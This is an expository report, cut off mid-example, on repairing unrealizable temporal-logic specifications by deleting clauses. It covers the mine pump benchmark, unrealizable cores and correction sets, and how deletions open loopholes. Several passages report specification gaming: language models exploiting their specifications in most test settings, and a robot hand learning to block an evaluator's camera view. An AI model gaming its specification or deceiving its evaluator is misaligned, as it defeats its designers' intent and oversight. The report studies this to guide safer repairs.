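# Dropping clauses from a task specification that cannot be met, and the loopholes this opens

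## When a task specification cannot be met

A formal task specification is a list of logical clauses stating what a system must always do, never do or eventually do. Engineers write them for lifts, traffic lights, robots and the circuits that share out access to a chip's data bus, and machine-learning researchers use them to direct or restrain agents that learn by trial and error. A synthesis tool can use the list to compute a controller, the program or policy that chooses the system's actions in response to its environment. The controller is correct by construction, but Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) stress in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* that this correctness is relative to the clauses, so flaws in the clauses can carry over to the controller.

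For some specifications, no controller can satisfy all the clauses at once. The author, or nowadays an automated tool, then repairs the specification by changing it until a controller can satisfy it. A repair allows behaviour that the original clauses ruled out, and some of that behaviour may be a loophole, meaning that it satisfies the repaired specification but defeats what the author wanted.

### The mine pump

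The running example is a coal mine where a pump removes the water that collects. Methane may collect too, and running the pump in methane risks an explosion. The example dates from 1983 and has become a standard benchmark. This report uses the version in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026), which has three yes-or-no variables. The environment sets two sensor readings, *highwater* and *methane*, and the controller sets only *pump*.

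| Clause | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Start assumption | assumption | At the first step there is neither high water nor methane. |
| Never-both assumption | assumption | High water and methane never occur at the same step. |
| Drainage assumption | assumption | If the pump has run for two steps in a row, water is not high at the next step. |
| Start guarantee | guarantee | At the first step the pump is off. |
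| Water clause | guarantee | Whenever water is high, the pump is on. |
| Methane clause | guarantee | Whenever there is methane, the pump is off. |

A guarantee is a clause the controller must satisfy. An assumption describes how the environment behaves, and if the environment breaks it, the controller no longer has to satisfy the guarantees. The author wants to prevent flooding and explosions, but the clauses in the table mention only two sensors and a switch. The author has in mind how these relate to a safe mine, but the clauses don't state it.

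### Clauses about time

A trace records one run of the system, with the value of every variable at each step. Specifications usually describe infinite traces. Linear temporal logic, the standard language for clauses about traces, adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Always" (G) means that a condition holds at every step from now on, "eventually" (F) that it holds now or at some later step, and "next" (X) that it holds at the next step. The water clause becomes G(highwater → pump). In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) express familiar learning exercises in the same way. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", driving a car out of a valley is "eventually at the goal", and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is "eventually always up".

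Small differences in these operators can change what the pump is allowed to do. In the table, the pump must respond at the same step as the sensor reading. The appendix to the same paper uses a delayed version, in which high water requires the pump to be on at the next step and methane requires it to be off at the next step. Under the delayed version, the pump can run in methane without breaking any clause. If water is high at one step and methane arrives at the next, the pump must be on when the methane arrives and need go off only one step later. The counts below use the same-step version.

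Clauses also differ in how a trace can break them. A safety clause forbids something at every moment, so a single violation breaks it for good. A liveness clause requires something to happen eventually, or again and again. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines a safety property as one where every trace that violates it has already done so irreparably after finitely many steps, and a liveness property as one where every finite beginning can still be continued into a trace that satisfies it. All six mine pump clauses are safety clauses. The bus arbiter in the paper by Georgescu and colleagues has a liveness clause, which requires that every request for the bus eventually receive a grant. However long a request has waited, the grant may still come, so an observer can never identify a moment at which the clause failed.

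Most repair tools work in a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification gives each side, environment and controller, a start condition, rules about single steps and their successors, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The last group has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

where GF, "always eventually", means infinitely often: if the environment keeps returning to each of the p conditions, the controller must keep returning to each of the q conditions. The attraction is cost. Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which, as Bloem and colleagues recall, gave the whole enterprise a reputation for being hopelessly intractable. Their algorithm for GR(1) needs a number of symbolic steps proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states,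 and they used it to synthesize a buffer designed at IBM and an arbiter for a commercial chip bus. The fragment leaves some things out (for instance, several independent conditions of the form "if this recurs, that must recur"). Even so, *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes it as expressive enough for realistic specifications, and several tools implement it.

### Realizability as a game

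To find out whether a controller exists, synthesis tools treat the specification as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment sets its variables in any way the assumptions allow, and the controller sees that move before setting its own. The controller wins if the resulting trace meets the guarantees. A specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every environment behaviour the assumptions allow. Otherwise it is unrealizable, and the environment has a counter-strategy, a way of playing that defeats every controller. Treating the environment as an opponent requires the controller to cope with the worst case as well as the usual one.

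Whether a specification is realizable can depend on who moves first. If the mine pump's controller had to choose "on" or "off" before it read the sensors, the environment could respond at the second step to "on" with methane and to "off" with high water. The controller would then lose even with all three assumptions in place. Kress-Gazit and Torfah let the system move first, so a verdict of "unrealizable" carries over from one paper to another only if both use the same order of moves.

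The mine pump is easy to analyse when the environment moves first, because the water and methane clauses each concern a single step. The three variables have eight combinations.

| High water | Methane | Pump | Water clause | Methane clause | Both guarantees met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | off | met | met | yes |
| no | no | on | met | met | yes |
| no | yes | off | met | met | yes |
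| no | yes | on | met | broken | no |
| yes | no | off | broken | met | no |
| yes | no | on | met | met | yes |
| yes | yes | off | broken | met | no |
| yes | yes | on | met | broken | no |

Four of the eight rows meet both guarantees. The environment picks the first two columns and the controller picks the third, so each sensor reading needs at least one acceptable pump setting. Three of the four readings have one. The never-both assumption excludes the fourth, high water with methane, so the specification is realizable. Turning the pump on exactly when water is high is a winning strategy, and it also satisfies the start guarantee.

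If the sensors in the working mine report high water and methane together, the never-both assumption is false and the controller is no longer guaranteed to be correct. Georgescu and colleagues remove the assumption, which makes the specification unrealizable. In the counter-strategy, the environment first sends low water and no methane, as the start assumption requires, and the pump is off. At the second step, it sends high water and methane together. The drainage assumption does not prevent this, since the pump has not yet run for two steps. If the controller switches the pump on, it breaks the methane clause, and if it leaves the pump off, it breaks the water clause. A reading with both hazards is a conflict state, meaning that the original clauses require incompatible actions.

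### Failures that look alike

Several problems can leave a specification's author without a usable controller or trained agent, and relaxing the specification is a sensible response to only some of them.

The simplest case is an unsatisfiable specification, which no trace can satisfy. Adding "the pump is always on" to the mine pump's guarantees would make its specification unsatisfiable however the mine behaves, because the start guarantee requires the pump to be off at the first step.

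A specification can be unrealizable even though some traces satisfy it, because the environment can prevent those traces. The mine pump without its never-both assumption is an example, since every remaining clause holds if the mine stays dry and free of methane for ever with the pump off. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem explain how satisfiability differs from realizability in *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*. Satisfiability requires only one trace of inputs and outputs, while realizability requires that for every input sequence a correct output can be built step by step, without knowledge of later inputs. Their clearest example is a clause requiring the output now to equal the input at the next step. Every input sequence has a matching output sequence, so the clause is satisfiable, but no controller can meet it because it would have to know the next input in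 advance. According to Bloem and colleagues, two early attempts at synthesis from temporal logic checked only for satisfiability and ignored the environment's role as an adversary. In Könighofer and colleagues' case study, many unrealizable specifications were satisfiable, so a consistency check would have passed them.

In the remaining case, a good policy exists but a given learner fails to find it. Yang and colleagues give a very small example. An agent starts in a state with two actions. On each try, one action leads to the goal with a small probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability; otherwise the agent stays where it is. In a twin environment the two actions swap roles, and the agent does not know which environment it is in. The task is "eventually reach the goal", and a policy that always picks the right action achieves it with probability one. But until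 the agent has seen an action lead to the goal or the dead end, it can only guess which action is right. The chance of seeing this within N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the chance after a thousand tries is about one in a thousand, and for any finite N, a small enough p makes it arbitrarily close to zero. The safety clause "never enter the dead end" has the same problem in the same two environments. Yang and colleagues also prove that a learner can have a general guarantee of near-optimal behaviour only for formulas that are always settled within some fixed number of steps.

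A learner can also fall short for more ordinary reasons. A reward derived from a temporal formula often arrives only when the agent has satisfied the whole formula, in effect at the episode's end. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) names this as a cause of under-performance in methods that learn without a model of the environment. A remedy may be to add detail to the specification instead of relaxing it. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar and Žikelić (2025) start from tasks described too coarsely for an agent to learn and add detail automatically. They prove that any run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original, so this change opens no loophole. Deleting a clause because an agent cannot learn it would open one, needlessly if a policy satisfying the full specification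 exists.

In practice the diagnosis can be hard. A synthesis tool needs a written model of the environment to prove unrealizability, and a learning agent often has none. Its developer sees a low success rate, which any of the explanations above could account for. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proposes an audit for agents trained on temporal logic that separates "the training method failed to learn a satisfying policy" from other findings, such as a clause that trades off against the ordinary task reward.

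### Too few clauses and too many

No controller can satisfy a specification with too many clauses, but many can satisfy one with too few, and the tool may return a controller that nobody wanted. Kress-Gazit and Torfah illustrate the problem of too few clauses with an arbiter for two processes. The clauses require that the two never hold the resource at once and that every request eventually receives a grant. One correct implementation alternates grants between the processes for ever, whether or not either has requested anything.

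The table of eight combinations has a similar gap. When there is neither high water nor methane, the pump may be on or off, so a controller that pumps a dry mine meets the specification. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use the mine pump specification as a shield, a component that blocks a learning agent's forbidden actions, and point out that the agent may use this freedom to run the pump when electricity is cheap. The same freedom also permits unwanted pumping, which the clauses do not distinguish from the useful kind.

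Agents that optimise hard tend to find such gaps. This is usually called specification gaming, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines as taking advantage of the literal wording of a reward so that the agent's behaviour departs from what the designer meant. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested language models in eight settings where unintended actions can score highly. Every model exploited its specification at a non-negligible rate in most of them. These rates do not transfer to synthesized controllers, because the tasks were not lists of temporal-logic clauses, but they suggest that a capable optimiser will often use a gap when one exists.

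An unrealizable specification is easier to notice than one that is too loose. When a specification is unrealizable, the synthesis tool stops and can supply a counter-strategy as evidence. When it is too loose, the tool finishes normally and returns a controller. No tool can certify that the list of clauses is complete, because completeness depends on what the author intended. Adding a clause to close a gap can also make the specification unrealizable again. Könighofer and colleagues recommend that an author who dislikes a controller's behaviour add a clause enforcing the desired behaviour and test again. If the new specification is realizable, the old one was incomplete. If it is not, the desired behaviour conflicts with the existing clauses. An author who drops clauses to repair an unrealizable specification risks making it too loose, an error that tools do not report.

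There are four main ways to relax a specification that cannot be met. The author can delete a clause, or weaken it, for instance by lifting its requirement only in the state where the conflict occurs. The author can also add an assumption about the environment, so that the controller must meet the unchanged guarantees only while the assumption holds. Finally, the author can rank the clauses, so that the least important is dropped first when they cannot all hold.

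## Finding which clauses conflict

Before deleting, weakening or ranking clauses, an author needs to know which ones conflict. The verdict "unrealizable" applies to the whole specification and doesn't identify them. *Debugging Formal Specifications* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2013) presents a diagnostic method tested on specifications with between 90 and 6,004 clauses. The method first checks whether any trace satisfies every clause. If none does, older methods that explain why a particular trace fails may be enough. If one does, the specification is unrealizable because of what the environment can do. The method then finds the smallest groups of conflicting clauses and identifies which clauses would have to change to remove every conflict. To explain one of the conflicts, it computes a counter-strategy for the clauses involved.

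### Playing against the counter-strategy

A counter-strategy proves that no controller exists, but it can be hard to read, because the environment's next move may depend on what the controller has done so far. Sometimes one fixed sequence of inputs, which Könighofer and colleagues call a countertrace, defeats every controller. The mine pump without its never-both assumption has a countertrace, since the environment can send the same readings whatever the pump does. Other unrealizable specifications have none, such as the clause that requires the output to equal the next input, where the environment has to see the output before it can contradict it. Könighofer and colleagues made 30 faulty versions of two hardware specifications, and a quick heuristic found a countertrace in 60% of them.

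The tool RATSY explains a counter-strategy by turning it into a game. RATSY plays the environment, and the user plays the controller, choosing outputs step by step. The user is certain to lose, but whoever wrote the specification presumably had in mind a system they expected to work, and the game shows where that system fails. In the mine pump, it fails at the double hazard, whichever setting the user tries. RATSY also draws a graph of all possible plays against the counter-strategy, so the user can discard some moves without trying them.

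In their main example, a controller decides when two philosophers may eat. They may not eat at the same time, and neither may stay hungry forever without eating. The food is either always poisoned or never poisoned. The specification is realizable, but in a simulation one philosopher eats poisoned food, which no clause forbids. The user corrects the simulated trace, and the tool converts the correction into a new clause: if the food is always poisoned, neither philosopher ever eats. The specification is now unrealizable. The environment keeps one philosopher hungry and the food poisoned forever, so the user can only let him starve or let him eat poisoned food.

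### Unrealizable cores

An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that cannot be met together, though dropping any one of them would make the rest realizable. The mine pump without its never-both assumption has a single core, which contains the water clause and the methane clause. The start guarantee is not part of the conflict.

To find a core, a tool can remove each guarantee in turn and check whether the remaining ones are still unrealizable. It puts the guarantee back only if they have become realizable. The guarantees left after one pass form a core, because adding a guarantee to an unrealizable specification never makes it realizable. Each check requires solving a game, so Könighofer and colleagues use delta debugging, which tries to discard large blocks of clauses at once. On their benchmarks, it was 157 times faster overall than going clause by clause, and computing a core cut the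 size of the specification by 90% on average.

Any counter-strategy for a core also defeats every controller for the full specification, because the full specification is stricter. The user can therefore play the game with the core alone. The heuristic also finds countertraces more often for the core, in 80% of cases.

A specification can contain several conflicts, and a core describes only one of them. In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2021) computed all the cores they could find within ten minutes for each of 40 unrealizable specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots. Twenty-eight had more than one core, 14 had at least five, and five had at least 50. The search ran out of time on four specifications, so their true counts may be higher. Resolving the conflict in one core may well leave the specification unrealizable.

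### Correction sets

Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem work through a small case in *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* (2010). Leaving out a pair of signals that plays no part in the conflict, a controller reads one input and sets one output under three clauses:

1. Whenever the input is 0, the output is 1.
2. Whenever the input is 1, the output is 0.
3. Again and again, the output equals the input.

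Clauses 1 and 3 form a core because the environment can hold the input at 0 forever. Clause 1 then keeps the output at 1, so the input and output are never equal. Clauses 2 and 3 form another core, since the environment can instead hold the input at 1. Clauses 1 and 2 are compatible because the controller can always output the opposite of the input.

| Removed | Left | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
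| 1 | 2 and 3 | no |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | no |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | yes, the output is always the opposite of the input |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | yes, the output copies the input |

An author who has seen only the core {1,3} might delete clause 1, and the core {2,3} would still block every controller.

A correction set is a set of guarantees whose removal makes the specification realizable. It is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a correction set. The minimal correction sets here are {3} and {1,2}. Each is a hitting set of the cores, meaning that it contains at least one clause from every core. In general, the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the cores. If removing some clauses leaves a realizable specification, no core remains intact, so the removed clauses include at least one from each core. Conversely, if the removed clauses include at least one from each core, the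 remaining clauses contain no core, and they are realizable because every unrealizable specification contains a core.

*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) applies the same relation to statistical test results that contradict one another. In one example, the cores are {4} and {1,2,3}, so the minimal correction sets are {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}. Every repair must remove any item that forms a core by itself, such as 4.

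Könighofer and colleagues compute correction sets by model-based diagnosis, a technique first developed for finding faults in physical systems. It starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works and an observation that contradicts the description, then looks for minimal sets of components that would remove the contradiction if they were faulty. In a specification, each guarantee counts as a component, and no observation is needed because the description already contradicts itself. The search uses an algorithm that Reiter published in 1987, which computes cores as it needs them and returns the smallest correction sets first. Across the benchmarks, this left 85 suspect guarantees, compared with 177 when presenting a single core, but took about five times as much computing time.

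The method treats all assumptions as correct. Otherwise, every assumption would be a correction set by itself, because replacing any assumption with "false" frees the controller from all its guarantees. But sometimes the mistake is in the assumptions. Könighofer and colleagues made six of their faulty specifications by removing an assumption from the original. No guarantee was wrong in these six, but for each specification the diagnosis still returned at least one guarantee that would restore realizability if changed, so anyone who followed it would have altered a correct clause.

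### What the smallest correction set removes

The number of clauses removed is a poor measure of how much a repair gives up, although removing as few as possible seems a good way to stay close to what the author wanted. Könighofer and colleagues also regard small correction sets as the more likely explanations of an error. But removing one clause is enough when it belongs to every core, and a clause that constrains many activities, as general prohibitions often do, is likely to belong to many cores.

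The arbiter that Kress-Gazit and Torfah use to explain unrealizability has a signal showing whether the shared resource is available. Every request must eventually receive a grant, and the arbiter must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. The environment can make this impossible by keeping the resource unavailable forever. There are two cores, each consisting of the prohibition and the duty to serve one of the two processes, as in the three-clause example. With ten processes there would be ten cores, and removing the conflict would mean deleting either the one prohibition or all ten duties.

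An automated tool has removed this kind of clause from the specification of a similar arbiter. Georgescu and colleagues recount that Buckworth and co-workers had a method for adapting specifications whose assumptions had failed in use. When a bus was locked unexpectedly, the method dropped both the arbiter's assumption that the bus is never locked and its prohibition on grants while the bus is locked. The repaired specification no longer mentions the lock. Georgescu and colleagues blame a search that stopped at the first workable repair and a space of possible repairs that was too narrow, so counting clauses was not the cause here.

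The philosophers example follows the same pattern. Each of its two cores contains the ban on poisoned food and one philosopher's right to eat, so the smallest correction set is the ban alone, which the user had just added to prevent a poisoning. The other minimal correction set contains the two right-to-eat clauses. Könighofer and colleagues prefer to weaken those two so that they do not apply while the food is poisoned, which changes two clauses instead of one but keeps the ban.

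In Maoz and Shalom's example, a lift must visit each of three floors repeatedly, but it may not move up when nobody has pressed a button. If nobody ever does, the lift cannot leave the ground floor. The prohibition on moving up is the only clause in all six of the specification's cores, so it is the only one whose removal is enough by itself. The next smallest correction set contains two clauses, the duties to keep visiting the second and third floors. Deleting the prohibition might be reasonable in this case, since the only result would be some needless travel. Counting clauses gives the same answer here as in the poisoned food example.

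The argument has limits. In the three-clause example, the clause that belongs to every core is a liveness clause, and the two that survive its deletion are safety clauses. A prohibition that conflicts with everything may also be a mistake. In 2010, Könighofer and colleagues took a specification for a data buffer and added a clause that forbade the buffer from ever storing data. Diagnosis correctly picked out that clause, from 110, as the only guarantee that could be changed alone to make the specification realizable. But the researchers planted the errors in their benchmarks themselves, so the results cannot show how often the method would pick out a prohibition that its author wanted to keep.

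A one-clause repair can also be spurious. In another of their examples, a user wants a bus arbiter to postpone its decisions while a certain input keeps changing, and the new requirement makes the specification unrealizable. Diagnosis finds only two of the arbiter's own clauses where changing either one could fix this. One requires the arbiter to eventually give the bus to a device that keeps requesting it. Deleting the other would make the specification pass the realizability check, but only because the controller could then escape its guarantees by forcing the environment to break an assumption.

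Published measurements are only indirectly relevant to this argument about the method. Maoz and Shalom report that the clauses common to all cores make up, on average, 77% of the smallest core in one collection of student specifications and 53% in another, which suggests that one-clause repairs are often available. Neither they nor Könighofer and colleagues recorded what kinds of clauses these were. How often the smallest repair removes a prohibition is still an open question.

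For the mine pump, counting changes cannot decide between the two repairs, because deleting the water clause and deleting the methane clause each take one change. Georgescu and colleagues use this case to show that logic cannot settle such a choice. The two repairs look equally good when the letters a, b and c replace high water, methane and pump. Once the names are back, most people would keep the methane clause, because breaking it risks an explosion. They conclude that an algorithm should keep both candidates and leave the choice to someone who knows the mine. Whoever writes the specification can also supply that knowledge in advance by ranking the clauses.

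Some automated tools now give the core to a language model. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a model translates a problem into formal constraints and a solver checks them. If they conflict, the model receives a minimal core and can either correct or remove a constraint that misstates the problem or, if all of them are faithful, leave them unchanged so that the system reports the problem as infeasible. The cycle runs up to three times. According to the paper, a model told only that the solver found no solution is likely to abandon "infeasible" as an answer. Someone writing a specification faces the same choice, because every clause may be correct even though no controller can perform the task.

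### How authors deal with conflicts in practice

In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students through a 13-week university course. After a four-week introduction, the students worked in pairs on specifications for a robot that travels to a target, robots that patrol, a robot vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. They used Spectra, a specification language with its own synthesis tool. The tool highlights the clauses of a core in the editor and lets the user step through a counter-strategy (*Spectra*, 2019). The students learned what the clauses mean but not how synthesis works, because the researchers wanted them to resemble ordinary software engineers. The data consist of 88 specifications in 599 versions and 2,809 chat messages.

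Of the specifications that the students committed, 12% were unrealizable. This probably understates how common the problem was, because students who checked a draft before committing it would have kept many failures out of the record. Unrealizability came up 242 times, in about a tenth of all discussions, and every team mentioned it often. One team tried to require that the vacuum cleaner's tank counter change only during cleaning or in its zero state, but this made the specification unrealizable and the team could not solve the problem. Four teams began adding clauses in small steps, so that after a failure they could suspect the newest one. This is a sensible way to debug, but it also casts suspicion on any clause that an author adds late to close a gap, like the ban on poisoned food.

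Cores often helped. A team working on the junction had required that cars eventually get to drive. The first core showed that this was impossible if the fog never lifted, so the team kept the requirement and added an assumption that the fog would repeatedly clear. The next core showed a conflict with permanent road works, and the team again kept the requirement and added a similar assumption. A third core showed that fog followed by road works could still block cars coming from the south.

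The tools became less useful with larger specifications. One team got a core of 14 guarantees scattered over the whole specification, and each check took at least half an hour. They searched for the conflict by hand instead, greying out paragraphs and adding them back in different orders to see which ones brought it back. Other teams did the same. Another team got a counter-strategy with more than 200 states and changed tactics rather than read it.

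Some repairs came from trial and error. One team wrote a rule with Spectra's "triggers" to make a robot wait for a green light, and the specification unexpectedly became unrealizable. The core did not help. After trying several versions, they replaced the rule with a counter and a true-or-false variable, and the problem disappeared. "So of course we kept it that way", they wrote. They did not yet know what had been wrong, so they could not tell whether the new clauses allowed something the original rule had forbidden.

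Six of the ten teams reported specifications that were not well-separated, meaning that the controller could win by forcing the environment to break its assumptions. Such a specification passes the realizability check, so the students often noticed the problem only when they watched the controller run. One team's controller met none of its guarantees. Another team had assumed that an engine fault would be gone at the moment the robot reached its starting point. But the environment moves first and cannot know where the robot is about to go, so the robot could make the assumption false by driving there. The team corrected this by letting the fault clear one step later.

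Every student reported bugs in specifications that were realizable and well-separated and that the students thought were correct. One team had written assumptions where they meant guarantees, which did not change the result of either check. Another team watched simulations for the cases they wanted to test, but some faults appeared only once in many runs, and the team had already moved on, believing everything worked.

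The study gives a fair picture of how beginners repair specifications. They add assumptions, reword clauses until the error goes away, and suspect whatever they wrote last. Ma’ayan and Maoz suggest, as one possible method, adding a few guarantees at a time and restoring realizability with assumptions before continuing. They left Spectra's automatic repair tool out of the course because they did not think it was ready, so the study does not cover how people use automatic repairs. The participants came from one university and used one tool, and the analysis is mostly qualitative. It does not count repairs by type, so it does not show how often the students deleted a clause, or how often the deleted clause was a safety clause. Ma’ayan and Maoz have published the specifications they collected, and comparing successive versions could provide that count.

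## Deleting a clause and what the controller may then do

Deleting the clauses in a correction set always restores realizability, but it may remove much of the specification. Georgescu and colleagues note that replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets their formal definition of an adapted specification, although it leaves the controller with no requirements to meet.

A deleted clause stops applying in every state, even if it conflicted with another clause in only one, so the loss depends on how widely the clause applied.

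### From four allowed combinations to six

Without the assumption that the two hazards never occur together, the mine pump's water and methane clauses conflict only when both hazards are present. The table shows which combinations the two clauses allow and which others deleting each clause would allow.

| Reading | Pump | Both clauses kept | Methane clause deleted | Water clause deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
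| neither hazard | off | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| neither hazard | on | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| methane only | off | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| methane only | on | forbidden | **newly allowed** | forbidden |
| high water only | off | forbidden | forbidden | **newly allowed** |
| high water only | on | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| both hazards | off | forbidden | forbidden | **newly allowed** |
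| both hazards | on | forbidden | **newly allowed** | forbidden |
| Combinations allowed | | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Deleting the methane clause resolves the conflict by letting the pump run in the double hazard, but it also lets the pump run in methane when the water is low. That extra permission is unnecessary because the water clause requires nothing when the water is low, so the two clauses don't conflict there. Similarly, deleting the water clause lets the pump stay off in the double hazard, but it also lets the pump stay off when the water is high and there is no methane.

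Deleting a clause can permit much more than resolving the conflict requires. Suppose a clause applies whenever there is methane but conflicts with the others only when *k* further yes-or-no conditions also hold. The conflict then arises in one in 2ᵏ of the situations that the clause covers. In the mine pump, *k* is 1, so the conflict arises in half of them. If *k* were 5, it would arise in one in 32, and deletion would lift the clause in the other 31 as well. The extra permissions also multiply over time. Leaving aside the start conditions and the drainage assumption, about a million ten-step traces obey both clauses (4¹⁰), but if either clause is deleted, about 60 million obey the one that remains (6¹⁰).

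Some repair tools use model counting, which means counting the behaviours that satisfy a formula. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) presents one such tool, AuRUS, which searches for repairs by changing both assumptions and guarantees. Both mine pump deletions have a count of six, although one risks a flood and the other an explosion.

### What the synthesized controllers did

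Georgescu and colleagues made both deletions with a procedure they prove removes as few assumptions and guarantees as possible. With the methane clause deleted, the synthesized controller ran the pump continuously, which must mean from the second step onwards because the start guarantee survives both deletions. With the water clause deleted, it kept the pump off permanently. Neither controller uses its sensor readings, so the first runs the pump in methane even when there is no water to remove, and the second lets a mine without methane flood. The deletions permit both behaviors, but resolving the conflict did not require permitting them.

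Better controllers satisfied the same two specifications. After the first step, a controller without memory sets the pump to "on" or "off" for each of the four sensor readings. With the methane clause deleted, the water clause fixes the setting for the two readings with high water and leaves the other two free, so four such controllers are possible. Two of them keep the pump off when there is methane and the water is low, so they break the deleted clause only in the conflict state. Deleting the water clause instead also leaves four controllers, two of which still pump out high water when there is no methane. But the remaining clauses do not rank the better controllers above the others, and a constant setting may be the easiest for a synthesis tool to compute.

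Georgescu and colleagues call the problem structural because a procedure that can only remove formulas cannot keep the part of a clause that still makes sense. Two controllers from one small benchmark show that a tool can return such behaviour, but not how often it would.

### Why an optimiser tends to use the spare permission

A plain synthesis tool may return any controller that satisfies the remaining clauses. A learning agent, or a synthesis tool with a cost function, searches for the controller with the best score, so it is likely to use whatever behavior a deletion permits.

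Call a controller careful if it satisfies the repaired specification and also obeys the deleted clause wherever that clause does not conflict with the others. Every careful controller is a permitted controller, so the best permitted controller scores at least as well as the best careful one:

max V(permitted controllers) ≥ max V(careful controllers)

This holds for any score V. The comparison has to be with careful controllers because no controller satisfies the original specification. The optimiser maximises V, which may differ from what the author cares about. If V omits something the deleted clause protected, the controller with the higher score can be worse for the author. The inequality also applies only to the best controllers, and a learner that searches badly may find neither.

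The inequality allows a tie, so the argument needs some reason to expect that the larger set contains something better. Core membership provides part of that reason. Dropping a clause from its core makes the rest realizable, so the clause must rule out every controller that would otherwise have succeeded. But it may restrict behaviour only in the conflict state. If the methane clause had read "when there is methane and high water, the pump is off", it would still have formed a core with the water clause, but deleting it would have added one combination instead of two. The author has to look at where a clause applies to find out whether it also restricts behaviour elsewhere.

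The remaining step is that an optimiser will find and choose the better-scoring behaviour. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values. The same paper describes a robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball, with rewards from a human evaluator watching through a camera. The hand instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera.

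*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a stronger result for a model in which several things a person values compete for a limited resource and the agent's objective includes only some of them. As the included things increase, each further unit is worth less to the person relative to the resource it uses, but the agent keeps reducing the omitted things to free up more of the resource. The person's utility eventually falls without limit. The proof depends on these conditions, which the mine pump does not meet because it has only two settings.

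Russell's "often" fits the mine pump, because whether an optimiser benefits from the extra permission depends on how it is scored. The score might reward saving electricity, for example, or keeping the water as low as possible.

| Deleted clause | Optimiser saves electricity | Optimiser keeps water as low as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Methane clause | The pump runs only when water is high. | The pump runs all the time, even in methane with low water. |
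| Water clause | The pump never runs, and the mine floods. | The pump runs whenever there is no methane. |

In two of the four cases the optimiser does not use the extra permission, so the deletion is safe there as long as the score stays the same. An author who saw only those cases might not notice that this safety depends on the score. If electricity became free at night, for example, the score would no longer discourage an agent that had run the pump only in high water from also running it in methane.

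### When a deletion does no harm

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a precise test for whether lifting a ban can change an optimiser's behaviour. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes go through an open door, past boxes that the robot must either push aside or walk around, and then through a closed door. Nobody has told the robot whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the closed door, so it treats all three as forbidden.

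A feature of the building is relevant if, for some combination of permissions, the robot's best route would change it. The carpet is relevant because the robot would cross it if allowed to. Two of the boxes and one closed door are relevant because the best route may change them if the carpet stays forbidden. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no best route changes them under any combination of permissions, so lifting the ban on moving that box would not affect the robot's route. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every route that could be best under some combination of permissions. In the example, it can skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

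The test requires a complete model of the building and a fixed goal. Moving the switch could make the third box relevant, and the test cannot show that it is safe to delete a clause about an object missing from the model.

A deletion can also be harmless because another clause happens to cover some of the same cases. Suppose the mine pump's author had added a clause to save electricity: whenever water is low, the pump is off. Together with the water and methane clauses, it would allow three of the eight combinations. Deleting the methane clause would then add only one more, the pump running when water is high and methane is present, because the electricity clause would still keep the pump off in methane with low water. But the electricity clause would now be the only one preventing a needless explosion, and an author who later deleted it to keep the water lower would probably consider the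 extra electricity and overlook the methane.

### Clauses that protect more than they name

The electricity clause protects the mine from an explosion without mentioning methane. Many ordinary instructions also leave some of their goals unstated. As *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out, someone who asks a robot to move a box usually also wants it not to break a vase in its path, scratch the furniture or bump into people. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it because its model of the task does not include the rug. *Law Informs Code* argues that any explicit reward function will leave out some goals that matter. A broad prohibition can protect some of the things a specification leaves out by keeping the system away from where they are.

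Imagine a robot that delivers parcels from the front desk of a small hotel to an office at the back. The direct way goes through the hall, and a service corridor offers a longer one. The specification has three guarantees and an assumption:

- Delivery clause: every parcel reaches the office on the day it arrives.
- Hall clause: the robot is never in the hall.
- Speed clause: in the corridor, the robot moves no faster than walking pace.
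- Corridor assumption: the corridor is always open.

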